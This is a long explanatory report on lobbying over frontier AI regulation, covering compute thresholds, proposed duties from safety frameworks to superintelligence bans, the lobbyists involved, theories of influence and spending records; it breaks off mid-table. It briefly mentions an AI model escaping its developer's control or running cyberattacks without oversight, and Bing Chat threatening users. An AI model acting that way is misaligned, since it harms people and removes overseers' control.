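# Lobbying over the regulation of the most advanced AI systems: what lawmakers hear and what they do

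## What is targeted regulation of the most advanced AI, and who lobbies over it?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts with the same underlying model. The developers are the few companies that train the strongest systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023, lawmakers in Britain, the European Union, several US states and the US Congress have considered targeted regulation, meaning binding rules that would apply only to frontier AI and its developers.

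The main reason for targeted regulation is catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties or loss of human control over AI. California's 2025 law SB 53, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An AI model must also have contributed to the harm in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

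Developers want to influence these rules, and so do people who think the rules are overdue. Lobbying is direct contact with lawmakers or officials, by companies or campaigners, meant to influence policy. A campaigner who spends half an hour with an MP for this purpose is lobbying, and so is a Google vice-president who does the same.

### How a law picks out frontier AI

The most advanced AI can fairly be described as "the most capable systems at a given time," but that is a poor legal test because a company has to know whether the law covers it, so definitions vary. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on capability relative to other models, capability combined with danger, or the computing power used in training. Some legislators have added revenue as a criterion.

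The most common test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer's chips perform while training a model. California's threshold is 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion operations, and the count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. One advantage of this test is that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. But a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and at that pace the largest training runs grow 64-fold in three years. Governments also accept developers' figures without verifying them. And a model can gain ability after training if it uses more computing power on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute thresholds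 and found none that imposes a duty based on this extra computing.

A revenue threshold applies to companies rather than to individual models. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", which is a company that has crossed the compute threshold and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This exempts universities and small firms from those duties. Oddly for a law about dangerous models, it would also exempt a new laboratory that has billions from investors but nothing yet to sell.

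Under the EU's AI Act, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators are to judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. Because this is hard to judge, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Combining the capability and compute tests seems better than using either alone, because each backs up the other. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the state's expert group, described any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what someone can measure.

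### What the rules would require

Proposals differ far more in what they demand than in whom they cover. From light to strict, the usual duties are these:

1. The developer publishes a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. California requires one and obliges large developers to follow what they publish, though the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribes no particular standard for the contents.
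2. The developer reports serious incidents to the authorities. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
3. The developer tests its models for dangerous behaviour. The EU requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as the plain-language guide in INNOQ's *General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Models* explains.
4. An outside auditor checks whether the developer does what it says. Illinois will require this every year from 2028, and the auditors must have no financial conflict of interest, according to the law firm summary in Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.
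5. The developer needs a licence. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only companies that submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems at all.
6. The state bans superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips human abilities or could overpower human institutions.

Voluntary arrangements fall below the first rung. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models before release with developers' agreement, but no statute requires them to take part. Emergency powers are a separate category. *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes a proposal to let a British minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency.

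The biggest step is from audits to licensing. An audit rule lets a developer build and release what it likes as long as it can document its precautions, while a licence requires it to get permission first. Much of the argument over "targeted regulation" fails to distinguish people who want the first four duties from people who want all six, though a lawmaker can sincerely support one group and think the other reckless. A single scheme can also combine both approaches. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists one by Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, and colleagues that would regulate training above 10^25 operations and prohibit it above 10^27.

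Even the proposed bans differ in which systems they cover. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the UK, defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition includes no numerical threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises a bill by two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, that sets a lower bar. Their bill would cover a system that only matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The UK draft partly closes this gap by also criminalising work towards AI that does AI research with little human direction.

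### Why "targeted" appeals

Most lawmakers who worry about frontier AI also want the benefits AI might bring. ControlAI wrote its UK campaign statement for these lawmakers. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) reports that 125 parliamentarians, including members of the devolved legislatures, had signed it by May 2026.

The ControlAI statement is four sentences long. It first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then says that specialised AIs, such as those for science and medicine, "boost growth, innovation, and public services". It warns that superintelligent AI systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it calls on Britain to secure the benefits and limit the risks by "delivering on its promise" to bring in "binding regulation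 on the most powerful AI systems".

The statement is skilfully drafted. A signatory gives up nothing that a hospital or a small software firm might want, and asks the government only to do what it has already said it would. Labour's 2024 manifesto, quoted in CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation*, promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The statement does not mention a ban, though ControlAI campaigns for one, so an MP could sign it with only published frameworks and audits in mind.

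California's legislators reasoned similarly, writing into SB 53 that the law should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A small regulator could also keep up with the work, because few companies can carry out training runs of this size and each does so only once or twice a year.

Targeted regulation relies on a distinction between specialised AI, which supplies the benefits, and the most powerful AI, which supplies the danger. This distinction is its weak point, because frontier systems are general-purpose and the same model may do both. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the Californian bill, "A frontier model could help cure disease or design the next pandemic." A light duty would sacrifice few of the benefits, but a licence or a ban might sacrifice many,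 and this is the best argument against regulation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on particular kinds of data could be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general tests, and a rule aimed at the frontier would miss it.

### Who takes part

Developers have the most at stake, since targeted rules would bind them and almost nobody else. Chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD sell the processors used for training, so a limit on training compute would limit their market. Investors hold shares in AI companies and generally dislike anything that slows them. The best known is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen has written that slowing AI down "will cost lives" (quoted in California Insider, *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*). Trade associations represent many firms at once, including firms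 that only use AI. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce had more lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2025 than any single company did.

At least some of them face opposition from risk advocates, the groups and experts who urge lawmakers to act on catastrophic risks. ControlAI is the most active in Britain. In the United States, the California Legislature's *SB 53* lists Encode and the Secure AI Project as two of the bill's three sources, the term used in Sacramento for sponsors.

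Other groups care more about present harms, such as damage to children, lost jobs, higher energy demand and copied music. Tanglis and O'Grady work for one of these groups, the consumer organisation Public Citizen, and their count should be read with that in mind. Unions and well-funded rights holders also belong to this camp. Bloomberg Government found that the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid more to registered lobbyists than Anthropic did. These groups sometimes support the same bill as the risk advocates, but they sometimes compete with them for lawmakers' time.

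AI companies also disagree with one another over regulation. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). The bill OpenAI backed would have shielded developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, provided they had published a safety plan and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic's head of state government relations called that a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a bill requiring published safety plans and incident reports. Three months later the Californian lawyer Sergei Tokmakov, drawing on reporting by Politico, wrote that the two companies were still lobbying for opposite kinds of state law and that businesses should plan for the resulting patchwork to last (Tokmakov, 2026). Yet both companies belong to the Data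 Center Coalition, a trade group that lobbies Washington on data centres and electricity.

### Routes of influence

Private meetings leave the least public record, since official registers may show that a meeting took place and its subject, but seldom what anyone said. Hearings and their testimony are public. When OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer spoke in support of the Illinois liability bill, for example, she argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and for a federal framework (Quartz, 2026). Written comments, which governments invite on draft rules and usually publish, give researchers the fullest record of what each side asks for. Companies also circulate policy papers uninvited. OpenAI circulated a 13-page paper in April 2026, and the French developer Mistral took a 22-point plan to Brussels (Rojas, 2026, *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic*).

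Drafting help goes further, because the outsider supplies the text of the law. Legislators welcome the help because they have small staffs and AI is technical. Risk advocates offer it openly. ControlAI, for example, hired parliamentary lawyers to write what it calls a "surgical" bill on frontier AI, presented it to the prime minister's office and invited any MP to take it up.

Advertising and election spending can influence lawmakers without anyone contacting them, so strictly they are not lobbying. OpenAI has bought a technology talk show. In American elections, the main vehicle is the super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Technology companies and their leaders had put more than $190 million into their super PACs for the 2026 midterms by the spring, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge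 Sums* (2026).

### How a bill becomes law

In the UK Parliament, a bill has a formal first reading, a second reading where members debate its principle, a committee stage for line-by-line scrutiny, a report stage for further amendments, and a third reading. It then goes through the same stages in the other House, and both Houses must agree on the text before royal assent. The government controls most of the time in the House of Commons and normally has a majority there, so its bills usually pass, while most others do not.

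An ordinary MP can still introduce a private member's bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel did so on 8 September 2026 with ControlAI's ban on superintelligence, under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government had already declined to support it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says such bills very rarely become law. MPs use them to force a debate and gather the names of supporters. Anyone who wants a British statute on frontier AI eventually has to persuade or embarrass ministers into backing it.

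Power in the US Congress is more scattered. A bill goes first to a committee, whose chair can decline to advance it. It then needs a majority in the House of Representatives and, for most subjects, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. Members therefore often try to attach a proposal to a larger bill that Congress cannot easily refuse, such as the annual defence bill. They also publish discussion drafts to test support before introducing a bill. Mollenkamp reported that one such draft, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, combined rules on model safety with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, meaning that federal law would override those laws. A company that wants no federal rules may need only one friendly committee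 chair or 41 senators, while a company that wants preemption has to win at every stage, as the risk advocates do, because Congress must pass a law.

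## How can lobbying change what lawmakers think and do?

A committee chair may let a frontier AI bill die because she disliked it from the start or because a lobbyist influenced the outcome. Political scientists have four main accounts of how he could have done so. He might have offered her something she wants, usually campaign money, in return for a favour (exchange); changed her mind with well-chosen information (persuasion); done some of her work because she already agreed with him (subsidy); or kept the option from coming up (agenda control). A large company can do all four in the same week. But the accounts differ on whom a lobbyist should visit and what should change afterwards, so evidence can partly distinguish them.

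### Four accounts and their predictions

If lobbying is an exchange of money for votes, donors should give to undecided lawmakers, because allies would vote their way anyway. Votes should then follow the money. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) reviewed decades of research on the US Congress and found mixed evidence at best that they do. Political action committees, through which companies and unions give to candidates, gave most to politicians who already agreed with them. The prices were also strangely low. The economist Thomas Stratmann's analysis of two farm bills implied that farm groups bought votes with an extra $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Nor could either side enforce such a deal in court. These figures predate super PACs, which spend on a different scale, so we can't use them to determine what election money does now.

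Lobbyists spend their days talking, which fits better with persuasion. A lobbyist often knows more than the lawmaker about how a bill would work or how her voters feel about it. She knows he has a reason to slant what he tells her and discounts it accordingly, but she may still learn something. Under this theory too, lobbyists should concentrate on lawmakers who could go either way. Yet in the studies Hall and Deardorff reviewed, lobbyists mostly visited firm allies, avoided opponents and saw undecided members infrequently.

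Hall and Deardorff's own account starts from the shortage of time in a lawmaker's office. A lawmaker cares about many subjects and can't work on them all, while a lobbyist specialises in one. So he provides research, speeches, vote counts and tactical advice to lawmakers who already share his goals. Suppose an office has 40 staff hours a week and spends ten of them on AI. A lobbyist who supplies a finished speech saves the office eight hours. If its priorities stay the same, two of those hours go back into AI and six go to other subjects, such as housing and pensions. An office that spends half its time on AI would put four of the eight hours back into AI. The lobbyist should therefore help his keenest allies, especially those who run committees. He gains even more from help that works only if the office takes part, such as an amendment that its staff must develop with him, because each staff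 hour spent on AI then achieves more than before.

According to the subsidy account, lobbying makes allied lawmakers do more but changes no one's opinion. The extra effort can still change the law. If legislators are evenly split on an audit rule, and only the opponents have outside lawyers writing their amendments, the opponents will probably get more of what they want. The account also explains why lawmakers meet campaigners who have no money to give. Both ControlAI's ready-made bill on superintelligence and a developer's draft amendment are legislative subsidies.

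Agenda control is the hardest form of influence to observe because success leaves no vote to study. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power includes the ability to limit politics to questions that are safe for those who hold it. Matthew Crenson later compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago regulated air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where US Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to the company's reputation, since it had hardly campaigned. A register of lobbying meetings would have missed this influence. If this account is right, some options will lack sponsors even when many people would support them, though an option can also lack sponsors because it is bad.

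### How true information can mislead

A lobbyist can mislead a lawmaker without telling her anything false. Suppose ten independent findings bear on whether a proposed law would do more good than harm. Five favour the law and five count against it, and each shifts the odds by a factor of two. The lawmaker starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If she sees all ten, the five favourable findings multiply the odds by 32, the five unfavourable ones divide them by 32, and she ends up back at 50%.

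Now a lobbyist against the law shows her all five unfavourable findings and one favourable one, perhaps to look fair. Her odds become 2/32, or 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. Every finding is true and she has reasoned correctly about each. The table shows what happens if she then meets someone from the other side.

| What she has seen | Odds that the law does more good than harm | Probability |
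|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Five findings against, one for | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| The same, plus one of the missing findings | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| The same, plus two of the missing findings | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| All ten | 1 to 1 | 50% |

She could also correct for the missing findings without reading them. If she knows that ten findings exist, and that the lobbyist would have shown her anything that helped his case, then the four she hasn't seen must all favour the law. Multiplying her odds by 16 brings her back to 50%.

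This works only if she knows how many findings there are and how he chose which ones to show her. If she thinks there are just six, she stays at 6%. If she thinks there are eight, she adds two favourable ones and reaches 20%. If she wrongly suspects that there are fourteen, she adds eight and reaches 94%, so a suspicious lawmaker can be as far wrong as a trusting one. If he had picked the six at random, she could infer nothing from the missing ones, and 6% would be the right answer.

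Counting repeated evidence more than once is a related error. Five unfavourable reports might all rest on a single company's estimate of compliance costs. The lawmaker should then count them as one, and with the one favourable finding her odds return to 1 to 1. A trade association, three of its members and a think tank they fund can easily produce five such reports. Risk advocates can cause the same error by circulating one warning under many signatures.

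### Capture, and how to prove it

If lobbying succeeds often enough, the result may be regulatory capture, where regulation serves the industry instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes the classic statement of this idea, a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established company but cost each customer only a few dollars, so the companies have an incentive to organise that the customers lack.

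Stigler's theory predicts that big developers of frontier AI will want some regulation, particularly licences. A licence application is a minor expense for Google but could put a start-up out of business. Dickinson, a law professor, makes this argument against new technology laws in general, and would rather have judges apply the existing law of fraud, contract and negligence. But companies can also gain from few or weak rules, which Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call "corrosive" capture. People on both sides of the AI debate therefore accuse each other of helping the industry. Both could be right about different provisions, since a licence might protect incumbents while a vague reporting duty might require little of them.

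An accusation of regulatory capture needs a test, because otherwise anyone who loses a vote can make one. Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that people often misdiagnose capture and that governments may be able to prevent it. Under their definition, quoted in the review *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, regulation must repeatedly turn from the public interest towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To meet Carpenter's test, the accuser must give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

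Suppose a state legislature drops an audit duty from a bill after developers object. To show that this was capture, a critic first has to explain why audits would have served the public, and a general appeal to safety is not enough. The change in the text is easy to document, and the lobbying usually is too. It is harder to show that the lobbying caused the change, because legislators may have dropped the duty for lack of qualified auditors or because the governor threatened a veto. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2014) points out that several generations of research have mostly produced partial correlations. Few accusations of capture in AI policy would pass Carpenter's test today, though they may still be true.

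### What studies of lobbying have found

The broadest study, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), took a random sample of 98 issues on which groups were lobbying the US federal government and followed each for four years. Baumgartner (2008) counted 214 competing sides and 2,221 important advocates, of whom 40% were government officials. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues, but when it did change, it usually changed a lot. Resources such as money, staff and lobbyists explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

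Money may still matter despite that figure, because wealthy groups usually faced other wealthy groups. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in wealth. On those, the richer side won six times out of seven when it was defending existing policy, but only five times out of twelve when it wanted change. The president mattered more. Existing policy had an estimated 88% chance of surviving two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was.

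According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defenders of existing policy often don't need to mobilise at all. A developer seeking preemption does need to. The study sampled issues on which somebody was already lobbying, so it provides little evidence about options that never attracted lobbying.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether political donations help people get meetings with congressional offices. The experiment was run with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In 2013 the group asked 191 congressional offices, all of one party, to meet about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The email to a random third of the offices described these members as donors, while the email to the rest described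 them as constituents. The emails were otherwise the same.

People presented as constituents met the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 2.4% of cases, while those presented as donors did so in 12.5%. When other senior staff are included, the figures are 5.5% and 18.8%. The two groups were about equally likely to get a meeting with anyone at all (43% and 48%), so the main difference was that donors met more senior people. The design is strong because offices were randomly chosen to hear about the donations, but the numbers are small. The 2.4% represents three meetings in 127 offices, and the 12.5% represents eight in 64. The study also provides little evidence about policy, since only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups.

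Ordinary voters can have some effect too. In an experiment by the political scientist Daniel Bergan, published in 2009, supporters of a bill emailed randomly chosen legislators in New Hampshire. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of research on message campaigns, reports that about three emails per legislator raised support by 20 percentage points, although a footnote gives the figure as 12. In a later experiment in Michigan, legislators assigned to get phone calls about a school bullying bill were 11 to 12 points more likely to vote for it, according to *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015). Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22. Bergan expects smaller effects on prominent, partisan issues.

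Both bills were minor and state legislators get little mail, so three emails are unlikely to move a US senator on AI. Volume may even backfire now that messages are so easy to send. A survey of state legislators in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* found that more messages made no difference to their responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on obscure ones. Reliable evidence of what voters think seems to work better. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled 10,690 New Mexicans on a spending plan and gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished, according to a summary of the study in the Washington Monthly.

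Professional lobbyists did worse in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023). In four experiments, the researchers worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and randomly chose which legislators would be briefed on which bills. In a southern state, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well briefed members face to face on bills to help veterans. In a northern state, a college lobbyist and the head of a trade association emailed legislators information about education funding and asked for supportive tweets. None of the experiments found a significant effect.

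Three of the four experiments were weak tests of persuasion. Fewer than 4% of legislators tweeted support in any group, and in the last experiment nobody did, whether briefed or not. The veterans experiment is more informative because the advocate met 22 of his 24 assigned legislators in person. They co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 16.3% in the control group. All four experiments took place after the bills had largely taken shape. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone is deciding what a bill will say. They also cite an earlier experiment by Christian Grose and others in which lobbying staff raised legislators' public support for a proposal, but only when the lobbying happened over dinner.

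These studies, none of which concerned AI, give little support to the idea that lobbyists buy votes or persuade legislators to change their opinions. They fit the subsidy and agenda control accounts better, partly because those accounts predict effects that the studies weren't designed to measure.

### Why AI may be a hard case

A member of the US House of Representatives may employ up to 18 permanent staff to cover every subject and answer the mail. Few congressional aides have trained a neural network, and one who has can earn several times as much at an AI developer. An office will therefore value help with AI more than help with farm policy, where universities, government agencies and rival farm groups can offer decades of data.

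More unusually, the companies that lawmakers want to regulate hold much of the evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Before 2020, outsiders could usually examine the code and methods behind leading systems, but developers have since become more selective about what they release. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of a model's weaknesses could help criminals or competitors.

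In the worked example, the lawmaker could correct for missing findings because she knew how many there were, but with frontier AI she often can't know. If a developer runs ten safety tests and describes six, only the developer knows about the other four. This is a good argument for published safety frameworks, even ones that set no standard. If a company says in advance which tests it will run, the lawmaker can see when a result is missing and ask about it.

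Casper and colleagues also worry that when lawmakers refuse to act without strong evidence, companies have less reason to produce any. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay rules, and they want early AI laws to focus on disclosure. By contrast, Dickinson argues against early laws because he thinks legislators who can't tell where the technology is going will write rules that soon become obsolete and protect companies that are already big. His objection is much stronger against licences and technical standards than against a duty to report incidents, which commits the state to very little.

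Developers' knowledge is also a legitimate reason to listen to them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safety tasks for which only a developer could take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security flaws and monitoring for illicit requests. Legislators would write worse law if they refused to meet developers, but listening to them becomes a problem when legislators have no other source to check their claims against.

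### How the AI industry exerts influence

Kevin Wei and colleagues made the best-known attempt to classify these influences in a 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy and sorted the answers into channels. The most common were these:

| Channel | Interviews that raised it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
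| Advocacy | 13 | Companies press their case on officials directly |
| Academic capture | 10 | Industry money and jobs influence what researchers study and say |
| Information management | 9 | Companies control what outsiders can learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to prestigious companies |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence news coverage |

The experts worried mainly that capture would leave the United States with no AI rules, weak rules, or rules that favour some goals at the expense of others. This is closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's version. The counts show what 17 well-informed people had noticed or suspected, not how much any channel changes policy. Some interviewees who work on AI policy may well have lost arguments to the industry.

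In later work on academic capture, Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which a large majority of computer science faculty had worked for big technology companies or taken their money. They also examined a widely read article that urged policymakers to demand strong evidence before making firm commitments on AI. Five of its 17 authors had business affiliations that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note later added to the article disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. These affiliations don't refute the article's argument, but a legislator who read it as neutral advice from professors would have given it too much weight.

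### Expertise of lawmakers' own

Wei and colleagues' proposals include more technical expertise in government, which Congress has tried before. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, with a governing board drawn equally from both parties and both chambers. The office's staff wrote about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. The new Republican majority cut off its funding in 1995. Critics said its reports were slow and duplicated work done elsewhere, and some conservatives had distrusted it since its sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence plan. Congress never repealed the law that set up the office, so it could revive it by voting to fund it again. Since 2019, a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, has done some of the same work.

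Britain has kept its equivalent, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which was founded in 1989, serves both Houses and is much smaller. Its main product is a briefing of a few pages that outside experts review before publication. An MP can read one much faster than a typical American study. But these briefings summarise published research, and they won't help much with the details of an amendment an hour before a committee meets.

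In theory, in-house experts can do some of the work that lobbyists would otherwise do, and can tell a lawmaker which findings she hasn't seen. There is little direct evidence. In the veterans experiment, a member of the legislature's staff gave the same briefings as the advocate to a different random group of legislators, who co-sponsored 26.7% of the bills, compared with 16.3% in the control group. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a non-partisan colleague more than a lobbyist. By chance, however, the staff member was disproportionately assigned two bills that were popular anyway. Adjusting for this shrinks the effect to 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be zero. An experiment with similar briefings in the same legislature a year earlier did find a clear increase in support, so the conclusion is plausible but not secure.

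For frontier AI, such an office would also need access to unpublished evidence. Its analysts could find published studies that a lobbyist left out, but they couldn't see tests that a developer never disclosed. Congress could require developers to give the office their test results and incident reports, in confidence where necessary. It would also have to pay enough to keep analysts who can interpret them.

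## How much more access do AI developers have than their critics?

No public record fully measures access, meaning the chance to put a case to a lawmaker, minister or senior aide in person. In the United States, companies report what they spend on lobbying but not whom they met. In Britain, departments publish ministers' meetings, but companies don't have to publish what they spend on lobbying. Both sets of records show industry far ahead of everyone else, but it is much harder to tell from them how much of that effort concerns frontier AI rules.

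### Money and lobbyists in Washington

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must report its federal lobbying costs every quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That was only slightly more than the $5.8 million that Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier.

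Companies that specialise in AI are increasing their lobbying spending much faster, from a lower base. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year before, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

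Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, broke down the second quarter by company in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026):

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
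| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

These six companies paid 324 lobbyists between them, about three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet paid 111. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists.

Lobbying totals vary by source. For the same quarter, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported spending of $3.57 million by Google and $2.69 million by Microsoft. POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million, while Issue One's figures for them add up to $4.4 million. The counts probably differ in how they treat subsidiaries and outside lobbying firms. Following one series over time is safer than comparing figures from different series.

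Counting lobbyists instead of money gives a similar picture. Tanglis and O'Grady searched federal filings for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, and found that 3,570 lobbyists had worked on these issues in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Only the federal budget, taxes and health attracted more lobbyists, although the comparison is rough because the form has no separate category for AI. The search counts a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in the year the same as one who worked on it full time. It also misses some lobbyists, such as any who wrote "energy infrastructure" and meant data centres.

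Outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, Bloomberg Government found. Companies should already include these fees in their own totals, so adding the two would count some money twice.

### How many lobbyists do risk advocates have?

Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of these pairings in 2025, or 82%. Everyone else accounted for 1,094, a ratio of about 4.6 to 1.

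The 18% classed as "everyone else" includes unions and universities, and many of them want research money or protection for jobs. Risk advocates therefore make up at most 18%, and probably far less. The corporate side is just as mixed, so the split does not show the ratio of developers to risk advocates. Walmart had as many AI lobbyists as Nvidia, and Medtronic, which makes medical devices, had slightly more. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 30 biggest employers of AI lobbyists.

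Nobody seems to publish a spending total for risk advocates, so the comparison relies on individual groups. ControlAI had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefing the US Congress and about three working on the UK Parliament, according to a 2026 assessment of its outreach by two writers, one of whom posts as lgonza. By comparison, six companies had 324 lobbyists.

Risk advocates are badly outnumbered in Washington, but at least some of them can afford the same kind of well-connected lobbyists that companies hire. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) filed in July from an address in Dover, Delaware, lists seven lobbyists working on subjects that include "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". Two of them, Chris Stewart and Anderson Ferguson, are former members of Congress, and others used to work for prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi and Chuck Schumer. The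 bills they lobbied on include the AI Risk Evaluation Act and a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and they also sought federal money for research on controlling AI. Anthropic's filing that month also listed seven lobbyists.

Developers and their investors also have access that lobbying budgets don't measure. Issue One points out that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen all sit on the White House's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council. Lobbying reports will not include what they tell the president's staff there, or most work before regulators. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, uses a consulting firm run by a former chairman of the federal energy regulator to represent it in a regional electricity market's rule-making. Tanglis and O'Grady found this outside the lobbying data.

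### One filing, line by line

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is more detailed than most, which makes it a fair test of how much a filing can reveal. This is the quarter in which the company spent $1.97 million. It chose seven broad areas from the official list: computers, science, defence, health care, consumer safety, energy and labour. Under each it described what its lobbyists had worked on. The longest description has 25 lines, which fall into these groups:

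| Subject | Lines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, export controls and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers) | 6 | Chip Security Act |
| Defence, intelligence and military procurement | 5 | The annual defence bill |
| Jobs and the economy | 4 | Workforce Transparency Act |
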